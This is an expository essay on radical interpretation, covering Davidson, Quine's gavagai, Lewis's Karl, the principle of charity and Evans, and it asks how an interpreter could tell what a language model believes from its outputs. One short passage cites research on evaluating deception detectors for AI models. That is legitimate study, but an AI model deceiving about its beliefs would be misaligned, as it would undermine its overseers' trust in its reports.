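# Whether an Interpreter Can Tell What Another System Believes When the Two May Mean Different Things by the Same Sentences

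## What an interpreter has to work out from an output

Radical interpretation is the task of finding out what someone believes, wants and means without knowing any of it beforehand. The philosopher Donald Davidson named the task in 1973, drawing on his teacher W. V. Quine, who had asked how a linguist could translate a wholly unfamiliar language. David Lewis published his own version of the problem a year later. All three faced a circular problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that nobody can assign meanings to a speaker's words without knowing what the speaker believes, or identify the beliefs without knowing what the words mean. Davidson concluded in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory of interpretation has to do both at once. Anyone trying to work out what a language model believes, if anything, from its answers faces the same problem.

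### A sentence about dinner

Suppose Ruth says, "Anna is coming to dinner." She is expressing a belief. The content of that belief is how it represents the world, and we can give it by stating when the belief would be true. For many English speakers, Ruth's sentence is true if Anna comes to the evening meal. In much of northern England, though, "dinner" is the midday meal and the evening meal is "tea". If Ruth talks that way, she believes that Anna is coming to the midday meal.

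A visitor can often tell that Ruth accepts her sentence before finding out which meal she means. Davidson called this attitude "holding true". It is good evidence because an interpreter can detect it without understanding the sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what the words mean in her language and partly because of what she believes about the world. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other.

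Ruth's content assignment is the rule that pairs each of her sentences with a content. The visitor has one too, and they have shared content when their assignments agree on the sentences they both use.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1. Let h(s) be how strongly Ruth accepts the sentence s, let c(s) be the content that s has for her, and let b be her credence in each content. Then

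h(s) = b(c(s)).

The visitor observes h, perhaps from how firmly Ruth answers or how she would bet, and wants to work out b and c. But the visitor could choose any other one-to-one assignment c′, which never gives two sentences the same content, and construct new credences b′ to match it. For each content that c′ uses, b′ is the strength with which Ruth accepts the sentence that c′ pairs with that content. Then b′(c′(s)) = h(s) for every sentence s, so b′ and c′ fit the observations exactly as well as the true pair.

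Here is the construction with numbers. Anna will come to exactly one meal today, and Ruth accepts three sentences to different degrees.

| Ruth's sentence | h | Content under c | Content under c′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna is coming to lunch" | 0.1 | She comes at midday | She comes in the afternoon |
| "Anna is coming to tea" | 0.2 | She comes in the afternoon | She comes in the evening |
| "Anna is coming to dinner" | 0.7 | She comes in the evening | She comes at midday |

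Under c, Ruth has credence 0.1 in a midday visit, 0.2 in an afternoon visit and 0.7 in an evening visit. Under c′, the figures are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. c′ follows northern usage for "dinner" and "tea", and includes its entry for "lunch" only to keep the assignment one-to-one. Both sets of credences add up to 1, so requiring that they do does not help the visitor choose between them. Three sentences and three contents allow six one-to-one assignments, each with its own credences, and ten of each allow 3,628,800.

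The observations rule out any assignment that gives the same content to two sentences Ruth accepts to different degrees. But the construction places no demands on b′, which matters when contents are logically related. If one sentence means that Anna is coming and another that Anna and Ben both are, an assignment that swaps these meanings may imply that Ruth is more confident that both will come than that Anna will. A visitor who insists on coherent credences can reject that assignment. Ruth's behavior, such as whether she lays the table at noon or in the evening, is a different kind of evidence that is not included in h.

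### Lewis's Karl

David Lewis (1974) states the problem most generally in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines a man called Karl, about whom we know every physical fact and nothing else, and sets the task: "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." P covers Karl's movements, the light and sound that reach him, the same details for every part of his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently.

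"The rest" has three components. M gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences. Ak lists his beliefs and desires, with their degrees, as expressed in his language, and Ao lists the same attitudes as expressed in ours. If we leave out the desires, Ak corresponds to h in the formula, Ao to b and M to c. Lewis's Triangle Principle states the equation in words. It requires that when a sentence of Karl's has the same truth condition as one of ours, Karl's degree of belief be the same whichever sentence we use to report it.

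Lewis placed five further constraints on a solution. The first is the principle of charity, which says that an interpretation should make Karl largely right and consistent. The second is that the attitudes we ascribe to Karl must give him good reasons for his bodily movements, which Lewis hoped to spell out as maximizing expected utility. The third is that Karl's attitudes must fit a convention of truthfulness. If we say that one of his cries means that a lion is present, we should find that he wants not to utter it when there is no lion, and that he expects the same of others. The fourth is that the meanings must come from a finite and reasonably simple set of rules.

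The last constraint concerns the step from an output to h. Lewis assumed that what Karl could be made to say normally expresses what he firmly believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or be secretive. To know whether he has such a reason, the interpreter must already know something about his beliefs and desires. So the interpreter has to infer h from the output, using a provisional view of Karl's mind.

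Lewis treated Davidson's problem as part of his own. Davidson's interpreter has Ak and looks for Ao and M together, as the visitor does with Ruth. Lewis thought that this part might be "severely indeterminate" by itself even if the whole problem had a fairly definite solution. He objected that Davidson's approach relies too heavily on speech as evidence of belief and neglects both what people do and the social practice of talking. He preferred to work out Ao first, then M, and finally Ak. He would base Ao on the evidence Karl had encountered and on all of Karl's behaviour, treating speech as one kind of behaviour among others. In the same way, the visitor would watch Ruth shop and cook before working out what she means by "dinner".

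Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not giving advice for fieldwork. He brought in an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize the question.

### What the interpreter may look at

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a rough draft, sorts versions of the problem by the evidence they allow. Davidson's interpreter has the behavioural facts, and Lewis's has all the physical facts. For artificial systems, Chalmers adds a third starting point, the computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the activity a particular input produces), its inputs and outputs, and its history. He would also include relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis's task was hypothetical because nobody will ever have a complete physical description of a person,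 but engineers can have something close to a complete computational description of a network. Chalmers therefore thinks interpretation is a more practical task for artificial systems, though he grants that no broad and reliable technique for it exists yet.

Someone who works from outputs alone has only behavioural evidence, and usually not much of it. Davidson's interpreter can at least see that it is raining when the speaker says "Es regnet". A person reading a transcript sees only the sentences, without the surrounding circumstances or any actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that for language models in purely conversational settings, there is little distinction between acting and speaking. It is easy to catch a model contradicting itself, but if the model takes no actions, it is hard to say what evidence would show which assertion, if either,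 gives its belief. The paper suggests that work on more complex agents may do better. A model that edits files or buys things leaves evidence beyond its sentences, but an interpreter must still guess at its goals to use that evidence, and the same paper calls the drives of language models an open and contested matter.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Even when the evidence fails to single out one answer, there may be a right one. Philosophers call the evidence's failure underdetermination and reserve the word indeterminacy for cases with no single right answer. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* defines the difference using two accounts that both fit all possible evidence but conflict, meaning that some sentence is true on one and false on the other. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes one account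 true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does.

Ruth's three numbers underdetermine her meaning, but they don't show that it is indeterminate, because a glance at her kitchen might settle the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harder case from Davidson, in which a speaker calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter takes her to mean green and to be right about emeralds, while another takes her to mean blue and to be wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between the two interpretations, and he compared them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, where we can pick either and stick to it. The comparison is imperfect, because the interpreters disagree about whether the speaker has made a mistake, whereas switching scales doesn't change how warm a room is. The Internet Encyclopedia says Davidson treated the problem as only about knowledge,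 but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the nature of meaning and belief, which on his view belong to overall patterns in behaviour.

Quine drew the stronger conclusion, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected. Chomsky argued that evidence underdetermines every science, yet nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine replied that translation is underdetermined in a second way, because rival translations would remain even after we had settled on a complete theory of nature, and with it all the physical facts. Since he recognized no facts beyond the physical ones, he concluded that nothing makes one translation right. His reply depends on counting only the speaker's dispositions to verbal behaviour as the relevant physical facts, whereas Lewis's P contains a great deal more.

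Lewis agreed with Quine that interpretation is indeterminate where the physical facts do not determine an answer. He accepted two limited kinds of indeterminacy. First, the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what each word contributes. Second, sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint, and several compromises are equally good. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations might both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He wrote that a proof of this would show him only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo and gave no argument for it.

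These positions differ partly over metasemantics, the theory of what gives a word or a mental state its content. In Chalmers's example, the claim that "+" means addition belongs to semantics, while the claim that it means addition because of how a community uses it belongs to metasemantics. Causal theories tie a state's content to whatever normally causes it, so a neuron might represent edges because edges make it fire. If a theory of that sort is correct, two interpretations could fit all of a system's outputs while its causal history favoured one of them.

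Interpretationism is the view that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, held a version on which the scheme of interpretation that best meets the constraints is "ipso facto correct". If the best schemes tie and conflict, the subject's attitudes and meanings are to that extent indeterminate, and there is nothing further to discover. Lewis added that the scheme must suit the subject's kind in general. A defective pocket calculator can have a certain number in its memory, he argued, because it is in the state that stores that number in other calculators of the same model, even if that state no longer functions as usual in this one. An interpreter who had studied only the faulty calculator's display could easily miss that the number was stored there.

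### Four standards for meaning the same

We need a standard of sameness to say that Ruth and her visitor mean the same thing by a sentence. Philosophers use at least four such standards.

Sameness of reference applies to words. "Snow" and the German "Schnee" meet this standard because both refer to snow. Sameness of truth conditions applies to whole sentences and is the standard that fits content as defined above. It requires more than a match in actual truth value, since "snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true but neither gives the meaning of the other. Davidson hoped to exclude such pairings by requiring a single theory to cover the whole language and fit the speaker's use of each word, including her use of "Schnee" around snow and not around grass. Lewis left open how much a truth condition should specify. It might cover only the actual case, nearby possibilities as well, or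 every possible world, and two speakers who agree on the actual case could differ on the others.

A sentence's inferential role is what a speaker would conclude from it and what would lead her to accept it. Two speakers' sentences can have the same inferential role but differ in reference. Lewis's postscripts discuss Pierre, who has heard of London as a pretty city called "Londres". In different surroundings, he might have heard that name used for Bristol and reasoned about the pretty city in exactly the same way. Similarly, if Ruth's "dinner" is her main meal of the day, she and a southern visitor will draw many of the same conclusions from "Anna is coming to dinner", about the size of the joint and the need for a pudding, but will expect Anna at different hours.

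That overlap might be enough for some purposes, and the last standard requires only sufficient similarity. *A Puzzle about Communication* (2021) argues that understanding does not require speaker and hearer to have the identical thought. It starts from Saul Kripke's story of Peter, who hears of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman without realizing that they are the same man. A standard of similarity needs an account of which differences matter. The hour of the meal may not matter in a conversation about the shopping, but it matters a good deal to Anna.

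## A linguist translating "gavagai"

Ruth and her visitor differ over a word or two but share the rest of English. In Quine's thought experiment in *Word and Object* (1960), the two sides share no language. A linguist arrives among people no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language to help. He can observe what reaches a speaker's senses and what the speaker then does and says. Quine called the linguist's job radical translation. The linguist produces a manual that pairs every sentence of the unknown language with an English one, whereas Davidson's interpreter later seeks a theory of what the sentences mean.

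A rabbit runs past, and a local man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

### From assent to stimulus meaning

The linguist can't test the guess just by listening. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". The informant volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist never learns that the informant would also have accepted "Animal" when he said "Rabbit". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and note whether the informant assents, dissents or does neither.

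To do that, the linguist needs the words for yes and no. Suppose he keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok". He can repeat the informant's remarks back to him, and if the informant mostly answers "Evet", then "Evet" probably means yes. Quine (1968), in *Replies*, allowed that this working guess has the same standing as the riskier decisions the linguist makes later. He added that French speakers already complicate it, since they say "oui" to a positive question and "si" to a negative one.

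"Gavagai" is an occasion sentence, which a speaker accepts only when something in front of him prompts him afresh. "The crocuses are out" is a standing sentence, because someone who saw them at breakfast will go on agreeing all day. Quine defined the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence S, for one speaker at one time, as the set of stimulations that would prompt him to assent to it. A stimulation s belongs to the set if there is some other stimulation s′ such that

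- after s′, the speaker would dissent from S, and
- after s, when the linguist asks again, he would assent.

Swapping "assent" and "dissent" in the definition gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the stimulus meaning of S is the ordered pair of the affirmative and negative stimulus meanings. It resembles the h in Ruth's example, except that it is limited to yes, no and neither and covers every situation the speaker might face.

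A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, not the rabbit itself. A good papier-mâché rabbit can therefore prompt assent to "Gavagai", and a real rabbit in deep shadow may not prompt it.

Even for rabbits, the linguist's sentence and the informant's will not match exactly. Quine imagined a local fly that is found near rabbits. When the local people glimpse an animal poorly but see the fly clearly, they all say "Gavagai", while the linguist says nothing. Quine thought that once a whole community knows about the fly, no behavioural test could determine whether it is part of what "Gavagai" means or part of what these people know about rabbits. The linguist settles for a close match and attributes the discrepancies to interference.

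The linguist would have much more trouble with "bachelor", because the faces that prompt a speaker to assent to it depend on whom that speaker knows. The linguist does best with observation sentences, whose stimulus meanings vary little between speakers.

### Cutting sentences into words

The linguist can also use queries to identify some logical vocabulary. If adding an expression to short sentences makes the informant reject those he accepted and accept those he rejected, the linguist can translate it as "not". A similar test finds "and". But nothing in view prompts the informant to assent to a remark about somebody's ancestors or the causes of disease. To translate such sentences, the linguist divides what he has heard into recurring pieces and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they form a dictionary and a grammar,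 which yield translations for infinitely many sentences. The linguist can check the hypotheses only against the translations he has already tested.

Once the linguist treats "gavagai" as a word, he has to say what it refers to. It might refer to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts (such as an ear still on its owner), or rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Whenever one of these is in view, so are the others, and anyone who points at one points at all three. To tell them apart, he could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. To ask this, he needs the informant's word for "same", which he can identify only through another analytical hypothesis.

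Quine left his imaginary language almost empty. Suppose it also contains the two longer sentences below, and that Tula is a particular animal.

| Sentence | Rabbit manual | Stage manual | Part manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gavagai" | There's a rabbit | There's a rabbit stage | There's an undetached rabbit part |
| "Ha gavagai emo ta gavagai" | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit | This rabbit stage is a stage of the same animal as that rabbit stage | This undetached rabbit part is a part of the same animal as that one |
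| "Tula sa gavagai" | Tula is a rabbit | Tula consists of rabbit stages | Tula consists of undetached rabbit parts |

The linguist points twice at one rabbit and asks the second question. The informant says "Evet", and all three translations are true. When the linguist points at two different rabbits, the informant says "Yok", and all three are false. The linguist will conclude from these answers that gavagais are whole rabbits if he uses the first manual, but will take them as evidence that gavagais are stages if he uses the second. Changing "is the same as" to "is a stage of the same animal as", or "is" to "consists of", compensates for the different translations of "gavagai". Number words must be adjusted too, so that "two gavagais" becomes "rabbit stages belonging to two animals".

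These adjustments depend on each other, so the linguist is free to choose them only as a set. Quine held that once we know which expressions of a language function as "every", "some", the pronouns, "not" and "and", we can determine objectively which expression means identity.

Quine had no doubt that he could make such a choice work across an entire language, but he gave no worked example. Producing one, he explained, would mean translating a language a second time from scratch while ignoring the existing dictionaries, which is far more work than translating three sentences.

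### Words and whole sentences

In each row of the table, the three translations are true in the same situations. If we identify a belief by the conditions under which it would be true, they express the same belief and differ only in what their words refer to. The rabbit example then gives no reason to doubt that the informant believes there is a rabbit about.

Quine said much the same about the example in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970). He complained that readers had taken it for the ground of his doctrine and tried to refute the doctrine by solving it. He wrote that the example at best illustrates the inscrutability of terms, or indeterminacy of reference. He gave a real case of this from Japanese, where a phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a classifier used for animals and a noun. We can attach the classifier to the numeral and translate the noun as "ox",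 or translate the classifier as "head of" and the noun as "cattle". The whole phrase means the same either way, since five oxen are five head of cattle.

Indeterminacy of whole sentences requires a larger disagreement. Two manuals must fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate some sentence so differently that a translator using either manual would reject the other's version. Quine's argument for this indeterminacy begins with physics. Many philosophers accept that two physical theories, A and B, could contradict each other and still fit every possible observation. A linguist translating a foreign physicist starts with her observation sentences, then chooses translations for her theoretical sentences that fit them. Since A and B both fit all the observations, he may be able to translate her as believing either theory.

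If one of the two translations is simpler, he has a reason to prefer it. But if both are about equally awkward, in different places, he has no way to choose between them. New experiments won't help, because both theories predict the same results. Asking her which theory she holds won't help either, because she will answer in her own language and he can translate her answer both ways.

How much of translation is indeterminate depends on how much of physics we think observations leave open. Someone who thinks they leave open only the most speculative theories has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those theories. Quine thought it extended to everyday talk about ordinary objects, but his argument doesn't establish that.

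In an example from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, the sentence "3 is a member of 5" changes truth value under translation. In the mathematician John von Neumann's set theory, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 5 is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and the sentence is true. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number after zero is the set containing only its predecessor, so 5 is {4} and the sentence is false. Quine and Harman both recognized a weakness in the example. The sentence had no clear truth value for a translator to preserve before anyone defined numbers as sets.

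In stating his thesis, Quine had said that two translators could agree in everything they were disposed to say, in both languages, except when translating. The philosopher Robert Kirk pointed out that they would also disagree in plain English whenever they reported what the foreign speaker had said or believed. Quine accepted the correction. He also agreed with Harman that we can report a foreign speaker's beliefs only relative to a chosen scheme of translation. Quine thought the question of whether the physicist really believes A or B was of doubtful significance.

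### Evans on white rabbits

The philosopher Gareth Evans replied to the argument about reference in "Identity and Predication" (1975). He argued that a translator only needs to pair sentences, but a theory of meaning has to explain how people who know a limited number of words understand combinations they have never heard. The way a word combines with others should therefore show what it refers to.

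Suppose the language has an adjective for white. The informant dissents from "White gavagai" when shown a brown rabbit with a white tail. If the adjective means "white", the part manual translates that sentence as "There's a white undetached rabbit part", which is true because the tail is white. The linguist could instead translate the adjective as "part of a white animal". But the informant agrees that the rabbit has a white tail, and the new translation would make him say that the tail is part of a white animal.

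The linguist can make a more careful repair by reinterpreting how "white" combines with a noun, instead of reinterpreting "white" itself. "White" followed by a noun then applies to the parts of any white thing of the kind the noun picks out, so "white gavagai" means "part of a white rabbit" and "white tail" means "part of a white tail". This fits the informant's answers. However, the rule now mentions whole rabbits and whole tails, and the linguist needs it only because the informant's use of "white" follows the boundaries of whole things. It is simpler to suppose that "gavagai" refers to the whole animal.

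Quine had already dismissed appeals of this kind. When readers proposed arrangements of screens to reveal what "gavagai" refers to, he answered that these could at most suggest which analytical hypotheses would work out most naturally, and that it was idle to ask whether this removed the choice or merely helped us to make it. That answer is fair if we want only a translation manual, but it is weaker against Evans, who wants to explain an ability that speakers have. In any other science, simplicity counts as evidence for an explanation. Still, Evans's test works because parts and stages combine with adjectives differently from whole rabbits. Quine's later "proxy functions" would pass it, because they reassign the reference of every word together, including adjectives. Quine called the reasoning from rival rabbit schemes the "argument from below", a name Williams (2008) also uses in *Gavagai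 again*. Evans's reply does not address the physicist's case, which is argued from above.

### Chomsky's charge and Quine's answer

In *Quine's Empirical Assumptions*, Chomsky objected that translation is no worse off than any other science. He thought a linguist, like a physicist, was entitled to a tentative theory.

Quine accepted much of the comparison between translation and physics. A physicist answers theoretical questions from within her theory, and a linguist who is asked what the native said answers from his translation manual. Each could have adopted a rival that fitted all the data equally well. But Quine argued that we have no standpoint outside our theory of nature from which to judge it, so we work within it and accept the electrons it posits as real. Rival translation manuals would remain compatible with even the whole truth about nature. He therefore called the indeterminacy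 of translation "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physical theory by data, and said that in such cases there is "no fact of the matter" about which manual is right.

Quine attributed Chomsky's resistance to an old picture of meaning. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes a passage in which he compared this picture to a museum where the meanings are the exhibits and the words are their labels. Anyone who thinks of meaning this way will expect "What did he say?" to have one right answer, whatever the behaviour shows.

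If Quine's claim about the whole truth of nature is correct, it answers Chomsky. But the case of A and B shows only that a translator who knows all the speech dispositions may still face a choice. The whole truth about nature also includes the speaker's brain and history, either of which might settle that choice. Quine did consider a bilingual person whose nerves link each foreign sentence to a particular English one. He said a second bilingual could have different links and still speak both languages exactly as the first does, except when translating. Each person's nerves would then record a private translation manual, but that wouldn't make either manual right.

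This argument persuades only someone who already grants Quine's premise that nothing except overt behaviour counts towards meaning. A critic who thinks causes or inner states help fix content will say the two bilinguals mean different things. The gavagai story doesn't rule that out, so Chomsky's charge stands unless we grant the premise.

### What matching responses establish

Though sceptical about other parts of the linguist's work, Quine thought that whether "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning is an ordinary factual question, one the linguist could get wrong. If the two do match, the linguist can take the informant's assent to "Gavagai" as good evidence that the informant thinks a rabbit is nearby, without deciding what the word refers to.

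He can learn some things about sentences he can't yet translate. A Martian could discover that "Bachelor?" and "Unmarried man?" go together for an English speaker by asking both in the same random situations, without knowing what either means. Comparing what prompts assent to sentences in two languages can also reveal real, verifiable differences between peoples. Quine cites islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept in the presence of a half-brother or a pelican, and apparently no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English speakers have a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but no equally short one that covers both.

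At this stage, the linguist can rarely show that his informant is mistaken, because he has been choosing translations that make the informant's observation sentences true when the linguist would accept their English counterparts. If the informant says "Gavagai" on seeing a hare, the linguist can either attribute to him the false belief that it is a rabbit or translate the word so that it covers hares too. Their matching responses in other cases are consistent with both.

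## A friend who calls a ketch a yawl

The linguist who sees a hare and hears "Gavagai" has to choose between attributing a false belief to his informant and giving the word a wider meaning. Speakers of the same language face this choice too. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of seeing a ketch sail by and hearing a companion say, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have a tall mast with a shorter one, the jigger or mizzen, behind it. The shorter mast stands in front of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl.

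The companion may have misjudged where the mast is and so believe something false about the boat. Or he may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for ketches. Davidson thought the second explanation more plausible if the man has good eyesight and a clear view.

Whether a companion is more likely to have swapped the names or misjudged the mast depends on how well he can see the boat. Suppose, for illustration, that one acquaintance in ten has the two names the wrong way round, and that in daylight people misjudge the mast one time in fifty, whichever way they use the names. The chance that a companion uses the names normally but misjudges the mast is 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.018. The chance that he swaps the names but sees the mast correctly is 0.1 × 0.98, or 0.098, more than five times as high. If people misjudge the mast two times in five at dusk, the chances become 0.36 and 0.06, so a mistake about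 the boat is six times as likely as swapped names.

A companion who swaps the names and also misjudges the mast will still call a ketch a "ketch". The listener expects that word, so doesn't notice that the two of them disagree about both what it means and what kind of boat they are looking at. At dusk this happens one time in 25.

### Testing the two readings

The listener can look for more evidence. Here are four things he might try, with the answer he should expect on each reading.

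| Test | If he misjudged the mast | If he uses "yawl" for ketches | What the listener assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the boat is close | He takes back the remark | He repeats it | He can see the mast now and wants to be accurate |
| Ask where the shorter mast stands | "Behind the rudder" | "In front of the rudder" | They agree on "behind", "mast" and "rudder" |
| Show him a drawing of a ketch | "A ketch" | "A yawl" | He understands the drawing and uses the word the same way on shore |
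| Show him a real yawl close up | "A yawl" | "A ketch" if he swaps the names, "a yawl" if he uses one name for both | He is still trying to name the type of boat |

A stubborn listener could resist any of these results. If the companion answers "In front of the rudder", the listener can suppose that the companion also swaps "in front of" and "behind", and so still maintain that he misjudged the mast. But then the listener has to explain why the companion joins the correct end of a queue. The listener could reinterpret "queue" as well, but each reinterpretation would require others. In practice he stops much earlier, because he takes for granted that they agree about queues.

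The tests also leave open a third reading, that the companion may have learned "yawl" from a wrongly captioned picture but intends to use it as sailors do. If his intention fixes what the word means, he has a false belief about what yawls are, but he will give the same answers as someone with a private meaning for the word. Davidson concluded that when others think differently from us, "no general principle, or appeal to evidence, can force us to decide" whether the difference lies in their beliefs or in their concepts.

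### From sentences held true to a theory of truth

Davidson thought we make these small repairs all the time, and that the same principles apply when we understand nothing the speaker says. He set out the method for that case in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), where the interpreter, like Quine's linguist, has no bilingual speakers or dictionaries to consult.

The interpreter starts by noting which sentences speakers hold true and in what circumstances. Davidson's example of a speaker is Kurt, who speaks German.

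1. Kurt belongs to the German speech community, he holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near them at that time.
3. "Es regnet", spoken by x at time t, is true if and only if it is raining near x at t.

The interpreter gets from 1 to 2 by collecting more cases, as any scientist would. The move from 2 to 3 is different because 2 is about what people accept and 3 is about what is true. If German speakers were always wrong about the weather, they might hold "Es regnet" true exactly when it rained, even though the sentence meant that the sky was dry. To reach 3, the interpreter has to assume that German speakers are usually right about rain.

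To cover a whole language, Davidson wanted a theory with a finite number of axioms for words and for ways of combining them, from which the interpreter could derive a truth condition for every sentence. He adapted the form of the theory from the logician Alfred Tarski. For the companion's English, two of the axioms might be:

- "That", spoken by x at t, refers to the object x indicates at t.
- "Is a yawl" applies to an object if and only if the object is a yawl.

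Together with a rule for joining subjects to predicates, these axioms imply that "That is a yawl", spoken by x at t, is true if and only if the object x indicates at t is a yawl. The listener changes the second axiom to interpret the companion as using "yawl" for ketches. This also changes the interpretation of "My uncle owned a yawl" and every other sentence that contains the word, so evidence about any of them bears on how to interpret the remark about the passing boat.

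Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth for a language. He required the right-hand side of each result to translate the sentence on the left. An interpreter who doesn't yet know the language can't check translations, so Davidson took truth as understood instead and required only that each result be true. That requirement alone would let an interpreter pair "Schnee ist weiss" with "grass is green". Davidson also required one theory for the whole language, and he excluded such pairings by requiring its results to hold as laws. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a law must also cover situations that never arise. If snow were some other colour and grass were still green, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false, so its truth condition cannot be that grass is green.

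*Belief and the basis of meaning* compares the interpreter's problem to one in decision theory, where an observer sees only an agent's choices and must infer both what she believes and what she wants. Davidson later used this comparison by taking preferences between sentences as his evidence. In 1974 his evidence was still the sentences a speaker holds true, and he needed an assumption about belief to get from them to meanings.

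### The two parts of charity

That assumption is the principle of charity, which has two parts. The first is coherence, which means interpreting the speaker as someone who reasons logically. If someone looks at a boat and says, "It's a yawl and it isn't," we usually suppose that the boat is a borderline case, or that he means it is a yawl in one respect and not in another, rather than that he believes a contradiction. A radical interpreter relies on coherence to identify the words for "not", "and" and "every", which give the theory its logical structure.

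The second part, correspondence, requires the interpreter to read the speaker as right about his surroundings. She can judge what is right only by her own beliefs, so Davidson has her assign truth conditions that she thinks are met just when the speaker holds the sentences true. He allowed exceptions for simplicity, for the likely effects of the speaker's upbringing and for errors the interpreter can explain. Correspondence matters most for Quine's observation sentences, and the interpreter has more room to find a speaker wrong about things out of view.

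Davidson held that anyone who wants to understand other people must count them right in most matters, so charity is neither generosity nor a guess that might turn out badly. Suppose an interpreter assumes instead that a speaker is usually wrong about boats, and the speaker accepts a sentence while a ketch is in view. The interpreter can infer only that the sentence probably does not mean that a ketch is there, which leaves every false statement about the scene as a candidate. If she assumes that he is usually right, she can start with the few prominent facts about what they are both looking at.

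This gives an interpreter a good reason to begin with charity, but it doesn't follow that the speaker is mostly right. Davidson supported that further claim by arguing that a person can have beliefs about boats only if they have a great many true beliefs about them, such as that they float and carry people. Someone who appears to be wrong about all of this is probably talking about something else.

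### Caesar, and a man with a martini

Davidson applied charity to a whole language. The philosopher Neil Wilson, who named the principle in *Substances without Substrata* (1959), had used it to work out what a single name refers to. In his example, a man called Charles says that "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and was married to Boadicea. Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the most statements true. Julius Caesar makes four true, while Prasutagus, the British king who was Boadicea's husband, makes only the last one true. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and falsely believes that Caesar was married to Boadicea.

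To count the true statements, we must already know what Charles means by "conquered Gaul" and "was married to." We use the rule to find the content of one word by relying on content that Charles and his interpreter already share.

Wilson's rule also makes reference depend on a count that can change. Suppose Charles adds that Caesar ruled the Iceni, lived in Britain under Nero, had two daughters, and named Nero as an heir. All four are true of Prasutagus and false of Julius Caesar, so Prasutagus now leads by five to four. "Caesar" then refers to Prasutagus, and Charles's true belief about the Rubicon becomes a false belief about a British king. That seems wrong if Charles learned the name in school lessons on Roman history and later muddled his notes. Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* offers an explanation, on which Charles's "Caesar" refers to whoever is at the start of the chain of speakers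 from whom he got the name, however many false beliefs he has picked up since.

Richard Grandy raised a different objection in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter who only tries to make Paul right will say that he is talking about the man in the garden. But Paul doesn't know that this man exists, so it is much more sensible to say that he has made an understandable mistake about the man in front of him.

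Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should attribute to a speaker beliefs and desires that relate to each other and to the world as much like her own as possible. She asks what she would believe if she had seen what Paul has seen, and attributes that belief to him even when it is false.

Davidson's allowance for explicable error brings his principle of charity close to the principle of humanity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is misleading to describe his principle as maximizing agreement, because his interpreter draws on whatever she knows of the speaker's history and psychology. The two principles still lead to different interpretations of someone with an unusual mind. Humanity replaces the assumption that the speaker is right with the assumption that he thinks as the interpreter does. That is more realistic for most people, but if a companion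 judges boats by a rule of his own, an interpreter who asks what she would have thought in his place will misread him.

### Whether the agreement is a discovery

An interpreter who follows Davidson's method will conclude that she and the speaker agree on most things. But she assigned meanings to the speaker's sentences with the aim of finding agreement, so her conclusion is not evidence that they agree. The method can discover something only if it could have failed.

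A language with 20 names and 20 simple predicates has 400 sentences that combine one of each. A theory for it needs an axiom for each of the 40 words, and together the axioms must match the speaker's answers on all 400 sentences. This test is weaker than it looks, because an interpreter who is free to choose any axioms can always pass it. She gives each name a different bearer, then has each predicate apply to a bearer exactly when the speaker accepts the sentence that combines the predicate with the bearer's name. One predicate might apply only to Napoleon, the Pacific Ocean and a left shoe. All 400 sentences then have the truth value the speaker gives them, even if he chose his answers by tossing a coin.

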